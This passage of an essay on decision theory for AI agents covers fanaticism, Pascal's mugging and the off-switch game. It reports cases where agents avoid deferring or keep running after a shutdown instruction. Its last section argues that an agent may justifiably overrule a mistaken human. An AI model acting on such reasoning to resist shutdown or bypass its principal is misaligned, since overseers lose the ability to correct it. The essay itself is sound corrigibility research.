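2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
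3. Enough slight reductions will bring the chance down to any ε above zero.
4. So a chance ε of some vast prize is better than the original sure thing.

Step 3 is arithmetic, so anyone who rejects fanaticism must reject step 1 or step 2. Rejecting step 2 is awkward, because an agent could then prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. The devil could charge it a small fee for each exchange and bring it back to the ticket it started with.

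Rejecting step 1 means that at some point no prize, however large, would make up for a slight drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and they argue against it with a second chain. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer modifies it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives the other time. This seems a clear improvement. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every modification was an improvement, the larger prize makes up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who denies this has to reject a modification that gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people, because it also gives a 0.1% chance of saving one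 fewer.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. He thinks it would be better to fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible than to save one life for certain. He distrusts intuitions to the contrary because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Neglecting a 1% risk is clearly a mistake, but the study doesn't show that it is also a mistake to neglect a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

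### Sums that do not converge

A fanatical agent can compare its options when each has finitely many outcomes. With infinitely many, expected utility may not exist. The usual example is the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Every term of the expected utility is 1, so the sum is infinite. If every second payment were a loss, the terms would be 1, −1, 1, −1 and the running total would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

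An agent with a wide enough prior faces this problem in every decision, as shown by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. His agent enters a number into an unknown environment, gets a number back, and assigns a utility to it. He makes three assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations so far. (A function is computable if some program can calculate it.)
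- These probabilities do not shrink too fast. Some computable function gives a positive lower limit for each of them, based on the hypothesis's place in a list of all programs.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

De Blanc proved that expected utility is then undefined for any input the agent has not yet tried. The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs produces for that input.

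1. No computable function stays above B(n) for good. If one did, somebody could write a program that looked up its own place in the list and produced an output greater than that function allowed.
2. For each record-breaking program, there is a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed and predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large in size as the record.
3. The lower limit on the probability of these hypotheses is computable, so B(n) exceeds one divided by that limit infinitely often.
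4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends only on what it perceives. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The paper suggested four ways to avoid this problem: let utility depend on something other than perceptions, use an uncomputable utility function, consider fewer hypotheses, or give utility a limit. De Blanc thought the last might be the simplest.

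The theorem doesn't apply to an assistant with twelve hypotheses about Alice, because the sum of twelve finite numbers is always finite. But a mugger could still exploit the assistant if one of the hypotheses involved large enough stakes.

Infinite numbers offer another way to compare some of these gambles. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers to assign precise expectations to many gambles whose sums grow to plus or minus infinity. The St Petersburg gamble has an expectation of log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number, and a chance p of playing it has an expectation of p × log₂(ω), so the agent can prefer a larger chance of playing to a smaller one. But this approach doesn't remove fanaticism, because any positive real probability of a prize worth ω still beats the St Petersburg gamble.

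Beckstead and Thomas found a further problem for fanatics. The St Petersburg gamble is better than any prize it can yield, since each prize is finite. Suppose an agent and somebody else each hold such a gamble. Whatever prize the other person's gamble yields, the agent would rather keep its own gamble than take that prize. But before either gamble is resolved, the two are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas showed that fanatics can't avoid cases of this kind without giving up an even more basic principle, that if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good.

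### Putting a limit on utility

Bounding utility stops the mugger if the limit is low enough. Suppose Pascal's wallet is worth 1 and the chance that the mugger keeps his promise is one in 10 quadrillion. If nothing can be worth more than a million, the offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁰, so Pascal keeps his wallet. A limit of 10¹⁸ would be too high to protect him, because the offer could then be worth as much as 100.

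It also shows which trade to refuse. Suppose x years of happy life have a utility of x / (x + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The dying person accepts the first five trades, up to 100,000 years, but should refuse the sixth. A million years would raise the utility only from 0.9990 to 0.9999, which does not make up for another 0.1% risk. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* recounts an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that utilities ought to have a limit. Without a limit, he pointed out, a person would risk a long and happy life for an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough prize.

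But an agent near its limit makes strange choices even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss where heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. Another option brings 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is very close to the limit, the extra second of misery matters more than the extra years, and the agent chooses the first option.

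A limit on value doesn't always stop unlikely possibilities from deciding the outcome. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia believe that past generations also lived extremely well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and improving everybody's life adds little value. If the past was terrible, helping even a few people adds much more. By the bounded standard, the utopians may therefore do better with a plan that helps a few people only if the unlikely conspiracy was real than with one that improves everybody's life only if it wasn't.

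The utopia example depends on counting all the value in history, but Alice's assistant can restrict its utility function to her trip, and there is a limit to how good a trip can be. A lower limit on utility is more troubling. If the designer sets it at −1,000, the assistant will treat Alice's murder as no worse than her meeting the man who has been harassing her.

### Ignoring small probabilities

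Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Many people do something like this when they laugh at the mugger. The blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that there may be a principled reason for such a threshold, though its exact position is still somewhat arbitrary.

A worse problem is that an agent can describe the same possibility as one outcome or as many. Suppose Alice's assistant ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 10,000, and assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to the harasser working at the hotel. It takes that possibility into account. But if it treats each of the 20 jobs he might have there as a separate, equally likely outcome, each has a probability of one in 20,000. The assistant then ignores all of them, although the danger to Alice is the same.

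Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair they call tail discounting. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside a fixed amount of probability at each end. It compares options by the expected value of what is left, and uses the extremes only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into 20 equally bad versions then makes no difference. But the threshold still causes sudden jumps. A chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. And if the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will still give up any sure thing for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite prize, which seems hardly more sensible.

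Small risks also add up when an agent takes them repeatedly, as with the model that answers a million queries a day. An assistant that ignores risks below one in a million would ignore a one-in-two-million chance of disaster on every booking, however many it made. Its designer could instead apply the threshold to a whole day's bookings, but would then have to decide whether to use a day, a year or the life of the product.

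The philosopher Bradley Monton makes a related argument, that people may ignore small probabilities because they live only once. Someone who takes a few very long shots will probably never win any of them, so a good average over endless repetitions does not help them. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and that maximising expected value is a good policy for all of them together. His reply seems stronger for software that runs in millions of copies, but no realistic number of copies would make even one success likely if each copy's chance were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

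### Making larger promises less probable

Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. It is a good answer, although Pascal later forgets it, because if his confidence fell fast enough as the promises grew, no promise would be worth handing over his wallet.

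The economist Robin Hanson proposed a rule of this kind, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes as a "leverage penalty". Under it, an agent divides its probability of being in a position to decide the fate of N others by about N, because very few people can be in such a position. The mugger then gains nothing by increasing the number of victims, since N lives multiplied by 1/N is always one life. Extending the penalty to every kind of stake would also avoid de Blanc's result, because the probabilities would fall too fast to have a computable lower limit, violating his second assumption.

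Yudkowsky objected that the penalty may apply even when a hypothesis is probable enough to take seriously. Suppose an astronomer believes she alone can warn eight billion people about an asteroid. Her hypothesis starts with a penalty of eight billion. Overcoming it would be difficult but possible, since it would take about ten independent observations, each ten times more probable if the asteroid exists than if it doesn't. With a penalty of 3↑↑↑↑3, no evidence that anybody could collect would be enough, so the agent would still dismiss the mugger even if he performed one miracle after another.

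Yudkowsky also considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that would take a lot of computation to simulate. He called this a hack and asked whether it was true. A universe full of real galaxies takes far more computation to simulate than one where the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, so an agent using this rule would have to favour the backdrop hypothesis.

A penalty on stakes can also make an agent less careful in ordinary cases. Suppose the designer of Alice's assistant divided each hypothesis's probability by the size of the harm it involves. The hypothesis about the harasser would then get a much lower probability because meeting him would be so bad for Alice, even though how much she would suffer is not evidence about where he works.

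### Stochastic dominance under background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) replaces the requirement to maximise expected value with a much weaker principle. An agent may choose any option unless another available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

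This seems to allow almost any choice when options are compared only by their own payoffs. Neither a sure gain of 1 nor a 10% chance of 100 dominates the other, because the sure gain is more likely to reach 1 and the gamble is more likely to reach 50. But Tarsney considers agents that care about the total value in the world, most of which does not depend on their choice. Because these agents are very uncertain about that total, one option can dominate the other.

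Suppose the safe option adds v, and the gamble adds V with probability ε and otherwise nothing. Let B be the unknown value of everything else. For any level u, the safe option makes the difference if B falls short of u by no more than v. The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and B falls short by no more than V. The gamble dominates if it is at least as likely as the safe option to make the difference at every level, and more likely at some:

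ε × P(u − V ≤ B < u) ≥ P(u − v ≤ B < u)

If B is spread very widely, it is unlikely to fall within the narrow gap of v and much more likely to fall within the wide gap of V. Wilkinson gives a condition for Cauchy distributions, which have a central peak and very long tails. If half the probability lies within a distance s of the centre, some large V will make the gamble dominate if s is at least v/ε. When the alternative is to save one life for certain, the condition requires an s of only 10 lives for a one in ten chance, but roughly 10 quadrillion lives for Pascal's chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

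Tarsney therefore thinks that dominance can require an agent to take many sensible risks while leaving it free to refuse the mugger. But this protection is weakened by his own view, as Wilkinson reports it, that a rational agent is uncertain enough about the universe for dominance to require many gambles with chances of one in a billion, and probably some with much lower chances. Wilkinson adds that the agent should be unsure which distribution describes the universe. Giving even a little probability to one with long enough tails may bring the fanatical conclusions back.

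It also seems odd that uncertainty about unrelated events should affect the choice. Wilkinson imagines a non-fanatical agent that doesn't know how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained. Because it isn't fanatical, it would decline a particular gamble if it knew the exact amount, whatever that was. Because it doesn't know, dominance requires it to accept. It could spend years on archaeology, knowing that the results would change its mind. Wilkinson regards this as a strong reason to accept fanaticism, but fanatics have a similar problem. A fanatic with one of two St Petersburg gambles knows that it will prefer its own once it learns how the other turned out, yet it can't prefer it now.

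Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that rejecting fanaticism in full generality conflicts with three plausible principles, namely that preferences never run in a circle, that agents respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. Someone who accepts a limit on utility would probably deny the third.

### When an unlikely goal has the most at stake

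An agent that is unsure of its goal can run into the same problem without meeting a mugger. Suppose it gives a probability of 99.9% to a goal with 10 units at stake and 0.1% to a goal with a million. The likely goal contributes 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to expected utility, and the unlikely one contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, about 100 times as much. Where the two conflict, the agent will serve the unlikely goal unless its probability is below about one in 100,000. If a designer gave one goal absolute priority over the rest, that goal would prevail at any probability above zero.

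*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. One person in the room on the right will die without help. The room on the left has four residents, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to a utilitarian theory, which favours saving the most people on average, and 0.01 to a theory on which leaving someone in plain danger is a grave wrong.

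| Choice | Score under the utilitarian theory | Score under the duty theory | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favours the left.

This result depends on the units. If the duty theory's scores were −10 and −1, which preserve the ranking and the ratio between the two wrongs, the averages would be −1.09 and −1.99, and the robot would go left. Szabo and colleagues assume that all the scores are already on a common scale, but nothing in either theory supplies one. As with the two hypotheses about what Alice wants, neither theory's preferences determine its unit, so it may be meaningless to say that one goal has a million units at stake and another has 10.

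A designer can choose the units by normalising the goals. One method gives every goal the same range by setting the gap between its best and worst available options to 1. In the example with 10 and a million units, the weights become 0.999 and 0.001, so the likely goal has 999 times the weight of the unlikely one. Another method gives every goal the same variance across the options, so the options between the best and worst also affect the scaling.

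The two methods can disagree. Suppose the assistant is choosing among ten hotels and assigns a probability of 0.45 to Alice wanting a pool and 0.55 to her wanting quiet. Only one hotel has a pool, and it is noisy. Five of the others are quiet.

- **Equal range:** the hotel with the pool scores 0.45 and a quiet hotel scores 0.55, so the assistant picks a quiet one.
- **Equal variance:** the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.3 for the pool and 0.5 for quiet. Dividing by these gives 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.5 for the hotel with the pool and 0.55 / 0.5 = 1.1 for a quiet hotel, so the assistant picks the pool.

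If the assistant had considered only the hotel with the pool and one quiet hotel, both standard deviations would have been 0.5 and it would have picked the quiet one. So under the variance method, its choice between two hotels can depend on eight others it won't book.

Normalising can also remove differences that matter. Suppose there is a 0.01 probability that the harasser works at one hotel. For Alice, that hotel is better than the alternative by 5 if he doesn't work there and worse by 1,000 if he does. Booking it has an expected utility of 4.95 − 10 = −5.05 relative to the alternative, so the assistant avoids it. If the assistant rescales both hypotheses to the same range, the expected utility becomes 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and it books the hotel. The original units were meaningful here because both hypotheses concerned the same person's welfare.

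Choosing units once and for all doesn't prevent fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that maximises expected utility, is unsure which theory of value is true, and prefers an option whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and one ranks it higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

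u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because every weight α is above zero, if one theory's utility has no upper limit, the sum generally has none either, however small that theory's weight. Dividing the weight by a million means that the prize must be a million times larger to have the same effect. An agent almost certain that fanaticism is false would therefore still have fanatical preferences. Normalising separately for each set of options avoids this, but only because the agent no longer has one fixed utility function.

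Szabo and colleagues looked for other ways of combining theories. They call a method k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, somebody could add theories with a total probability of at most k that would settle the ranking on their own. They proved that averaging scores by probability is fanatical for every k above zero, however small. They also proved results for two alternatives:

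- **Trimmed mean:** for each option, the agent discards the theories that give the lowest scores, as long as their total probability is at most k, and does the same with the highest. It averages the rest. Theories with a total probability of k or less can't take over, but slightly more probable ones can.
- **Median:** the agent uses the middle score, counting each theory by its probability. No group of theories with a total probability below one half can take over in this way.

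With k set at 0.1, the firefighting robot ignores the duty theory and goes left. But the median lets a theory with a probability of 51% overrule all the others, however high the stakes are under them. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may be a serious drawback and suggest trimming a moderate amount instead. Even moderate trimming would be dangerous if Alice's assistant applied it to its hypotheses about her. With k at 0.1, the assistant would discard a 1% chance that the harasser works at the hotel, even if he were planning to kill her.

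## How the chance of being wrong gives an AI agent a reason to defer

So far, Alice's assistant has had to decide on its own whether a 1% chance that her harasser works at a hotel is reason enough not to book it. If it can reach Alice, it can defer to her instead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an agent that maximises expected utility would choose to defer.

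### The game and its theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were mainly interested in shutdown. An agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They wanted to know whether this changes when the agent's goal is to satisfy a human and it is unsure what she wants.

The agent moves first and has three options:

- **Act:** it carries out some action without giving the human a chance to stop it. The action is worth U to her. She knows U, but the agent has only a prior over it.
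- **Switch itself off:** this is worth 0.
- **Defer:** it announces the action and waits. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Disabling the off switch counts as acting. For Alice's assistant, switching off just means dropping the booking.

A rational human approves the action if U is above zero and vetoes it if U is below zero. The theorem says that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better than both if the agent gives a positive probability to the action's being good for her and a positive probability to its being bad. The proof is short:

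1. If the agent defers, the human gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Deferring is therefore worth whichever is larger, U or 0.
2. The larger of U and 0 is never less than U and never less than 0. This remains true when the agent averages over its prior, so deferring has at least as much expected utility as acting or switching off.
3. Deferring and acting have different results only when U is negative, and deferring then avoids the loss. So the advantage of deferring over acting is the probability of harm times the average harm.
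4. Deferring and switching off have different results only when U is positive. So the advantage of deferring over switching off is the probability of benefit times the average benefit.
5. If both probabilities are above zero, so are both advantages.

Regularity helps here because an agent that gives harm zero probability sees no advantage in asking, so even a slight disadvantage would stop it from asking.

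For deferring to be worthwhile, the human's answer must also depend on what the action is worth to her. Suppose Alice decided by tossing a coin. If booking had an expected utility of 10, proposing it would have an expected utility of only 5, so the assistant would book without asking. Likewise, an agent that regards being switched off as a random event has a reason to prevent it.

### What asking is worth

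Stuart Russell, who helped prove the theorem, illustrated it with a hotel booking in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses the same example. An AI assistant thinks a hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking it has an expected utility of 10. There is a 0.6 chance that she would approve, and the hotels she would approve are worth 30 to her on average, so asking her first has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is better by 8, which is the 0.4 probability that the booking would harm her times the average harm of 20.

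If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking has an expected utility of 40 and asking has 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. It still asks, but it now gains only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 by doing so.

The gain from asking can be far smaller when harm is very unlikely. If booking has a one-in-a-million chance of lowering Alice's utility by 1,000, asking is worth 0.001. The theorem assumes that asking does not itself lower her utility, but Alice has to stop what she is doing and read the message. If this interruption lowers her utility by 0.01, the assistant doesn't ask. But if the true chance of harm is one in 10,000, asking is worth 0.1, ten times the loss from the interruption, so the assistant should have asked. The gain and the loss are equal at a probability of one in 100,000, and few methods for estimating small probabilities could reliably determine whether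 a hotel's risk is above or below that. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because 9,999 bookings out of 10,000 would turn out fine.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that always checks with its owner before acting, even to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. They conclude that the best policy will usually include some actions taken without asking.

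A designer might try to encourage an agent to defer by making it less sure of itself than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in a model where the agent gets a noisy hint about what each customer wants. Exaggerating the agent's uncertainty made it more willing to defer, but past a certain point it also made the agent less useful, because it paid too little attention to the hints. The agent was most useful to its customers when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Exaggerating its uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

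Repeated decisions can give the agent a reason to stay on when told to switch off. In an example from Freedman and Gleave, a game lasts 100 rounds, and the agent can take an action worth −1 or an action worth 1. It proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to switch off. The agent learns that this action was bad, but it still has 99 rounds to find a better one, so it stays on and does nothing for the moment. Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third answer, "wait". If she still tells the agent to switch off, it can infer that it has nothing useful left to do, but this inference is sound only if she never makes mistakes.

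### When the human may be wrong

Suppose the human presses the wrong button with probability e, whatever the action is worth. Let H be the probability of harm times the average harm, and B the probability of benefit times the average benefit. Acting has an expected utility of B − H. Deferring has (1 − e) × B − e × H, because the human lets through most of the good actions and a few of the bad ones. Deferring is better than acting when

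(1 − e) × H > e × B

The left side is the harm her correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost through her mistaken vetoes. The condition holds when e is less than H / (H + B).

| What booking may be worth to Alice | H | B | The assistant asks if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
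| −1,000 with probability one in 10,000, otherwise 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.8% |
| −1,000 with probability one in a million, otherwise 2 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.05% |

The 1.2% in the table comes from Neth's main example. If Alice gives the wrong answer more than about one time in 80, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

When both kinds of error are rare, the assistant asks Alice roughly when its own chance of being wrong, times the harm that would do, is greater than Alice's chance of being wrong, times the benefit she would lose. In the last row of the table, the potential harm is 500 times the potential benefit, but the assistant still asks only if Alice errs less than once in 2,000 decisions.

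H and B swap places if acting looks worse than doing nothing. Suppose the probability that the harasser works at the hotel is 0.01, and the hotel is otherwise worth 2. Booking has negative expected utility, so the assistant must choose between asking Alice and dropping the idea. It will ask only if her error rate is below about 17%. Above that, the risk that she would mistakenly approve a hotel where the harasser works outweighs the chance of a pleasant stay.

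Neth expects mistakes because the assistant may mishear Alice, she may lie about what she wants, or she may be deceiving herself. A designer could try to make the assistant assume that she is always right, but an assistant that understood people so poorly would do badly at many other tasks. For any e above zero, however small, some prior will make the agent confident enough to act without asking.

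People can also appear to make mistakes when they haven't. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone choosing between two options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she can rank everything will treat the switch as an error and overestimate e, which makes it less willing to defer.

The formula above treats mistaken approvals and mistaken vetoes as equally likely. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow them to differ, and they allow the agent to have any prior over U. On their analysis, the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. If she wrongly vetoes good actions with probability v and wrongly approves bad ones with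 probability w, the agent prefers deferring to acting when

(1 − w) × H > v × B

Mistaken vetoes therefore discourage the agent from asking much more than mistaken approvals do. If Alice never vetoes a good hotel, the assistant gains by asking even if she overlooks 99% of the bad ones. With the range of −10 to 90, it stops asking once she vetoes more than about 1.2% of the good hotels, even if she catches every bad one. So an agent may readily defer to someone who approves nearly everything, even though supervising it hardly protects her.

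Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistake as the choice of a human who wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli and colleagues call this unrealistic, but it makes no difference when there are only two buttons, because the only possible mistake is pressing the worse one. A more serious problem is that five numbers are enough only if her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a good hotel is equally likely to be worth 1 or 99, and Alice wrongly vetoes a tenth of the hotels worth 1 and none of the others. Her error rate for good hotels is 5% and their average value is 50, which suggests an average loss of 2.5 per good hotel, when the true average is 0.05.

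People probably do make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the model of a noisily rational human assumes. For that model, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact point at which deference stops. If the agent's prior over U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it defers when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

where β is the noise in the human's choices. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 29, about the same as for the range of −10 to 90, the agent defers as long as β is no higher than about 10. At that level, she would wrongly veto 27% of hotels worth 10 but only 2% of those worth 40. If she were equally likely to err about every hotel, the agent would stop deferring at an error rate of about 2.6%. Neth's example therefore makes deference look somewhat more fragile than it would be with a human whose mistakes are mostly about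 things that hardly matter.

### Listening without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about the value of information. Good showed that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Hosiasson anticipated Good's argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey did so in an unpublished note.

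Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse gains $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so not betting is better. But one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. A gambler who first hears an accurate weather forecast can back the right horse and expect to gain 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = $0.25.

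Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the proof comes down to the order of two operations. An agent that chooses now averages over the possible evidence E and then picks the best act A. An agent that learns first picks the best act for each piece of evidence and then averages:

max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A given E) ≤ Σ P(E) × max over A of EU(A given E)

The right side can't be smaller, because an agent that learns first is free to choose the same act whatever it learns.

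An agent that defers gives up this freedom. As Neth points out, an assistant that defers can't book the hotel after Alice says no. Suppose the hotel's value is between −10 and 90 and Alice's error rate is 2%. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and deferring has 0.98 × 40.5 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 39.68. If the assistant could listen to her answer and still make the choice itself, a veto would make it about 84% sure that she dislikes the hotel. But it would lose only 5 on average if she does and gain 45 if she doesn't, so booking would still have an expected utility of about 2.8. The assistant would book whatever she said, leaving Alice no control over the outcome. Listening would therefore have an expected utility of exactly 40, the same as booking without asking, which is consistent with the theorem about information.

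*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that use a set of probability distributions and judge each policy by its worst expected result. Free information can harm such an agent if the agent has to act on what it learns, but not if it can ignore the information.

Skyrms notes that Good's theorem holds only if gathering the evidence does not spoil the options. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent would refuse a free look inside the closed box, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that information can lower expected utility in games, where an agent's acts may change how likely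 each state is.

Neth concentrates on another condition, that the agent must be certain it will update by conditioning. An agent that always conditions correctly still fails this condition if it has any doubt that it will. Neth thinks agents should have this doubt, because exact conditioning is too hard to compute in many realistic problems and any physical machine can malfunction. Regularity, the principle that stops an agent from ignoring possible harms, leads to the same conclusion, because a failure to condition is possible.

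Suppose Alice is always right, and the assistant listens to her and then decides for itself. The assistant thinks there is a probability d that a fault will make it mistake her yes for a no, or her no for a yes. With the range of −10 to 90, listening has an expected utility of (1 − d) × 40.5 − d × 0.5, which falls below 40 when d is more than about 1.2%. The limit is the same for Alice's own mistakes, because misreading her answer has the same effect as her giving the wrong one. Neth proved that an agent with any doubt about its updating will face some decision in which it should refuse free information.

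Designers can avoid this problem by having Alice's answer take effect automatically, so that it no longer matters how the assistant updates on it. But the assistant may then avoid asking her because she might be wrong. If the assistant keeps the final decision, her mistakes give it no reason to avoid listening, but it may listen and then ignore her.

### When each side knows something the other does not

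In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues consider what happens when the AI has information that she lacks. They find that even if she is perfectly rational, the best plan for her can require the AI to act without asking.

In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes some code, which is equally likely to be legacy code that suits version 1.0 or modern code that suits version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

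| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because approving would be worth (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should approve, because approving would be worth (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2 on average. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking has an expected utility of (0 + 2) / 2 = 1.

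The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. The legacy code is worth 1 on average. The person approves modern code if she has version 2.0, which makes it worth 2.5 on average. The plan has an expected utility of 1.75. It works because legacy code at worst fails harmlessly, while modern code can crash the computer.

In this example, the problem goes away if the assistant can tell her which kind of code it has written. She then approves exactly when the code suits her computer, which raises the expected utility to 2. In general, Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing useful that she doesn't. If the human can tell the AI everything she has observed, the AI never needs to defer.

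Between these extremes, more information can lead to less deference. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask. If she can see the whole number, the best plan has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the expected utility rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send more messages can also make it ask less often if the messages can't convey everything it knows.

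Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that avoids shutdown only when this is best for the human is still a concern, because "best" here means best according to the payoffs in the model, which may not capture everything she cares about. If the crash also destroyed a year of somebody's work and the model gave it a payoff of −5, the plan would be best according to the model but not for her.

Agents may also fail to defer when several of them work for one person. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign for a noisily rational marketing manager who knows what both campaigns would earn. If both run, they share a budget, and the total profit is 0.4 times what the first would earn alone plus 0.6 times what the second would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other to lose 0.48. If the other campaign were cancelled, either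 agent would ask the manager, because asking is worth 0.49 and launching without asking is worth 0.48.

But if the second agent launches its campaign without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from asking, because the manager might then run only the second agent's campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent has a similar reason to launch if the first does. Both launching is the only pair of definite choices that neither agent would want to change alone. This happens because each campaign affects the other's value. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the profits add up independently, agents that would each defer alone will also defer together.

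### Overruling a mistaken human

An agent that refuses to defer may be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler barely understands what an off switch does, so giving the child one would be irresponsible. More generally, an agent that is certain what an action is worth has nothing to learn from the human, so it gains nothing by deferring and may lose if she is wrong. Neth's assistant could be defended in the same way, because it estimates that Alice would lose more from her mistaken vetoes than she would gain from her correct ones.

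Neth accepts that this reasoning is sound if the assistant's prior is reasonable, but an assistant with a strange prior will reason the same way. The off-switch game was attractive because it is very hard to write down what people want, and designers wouldn't have to get this right if the agent always deferred. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

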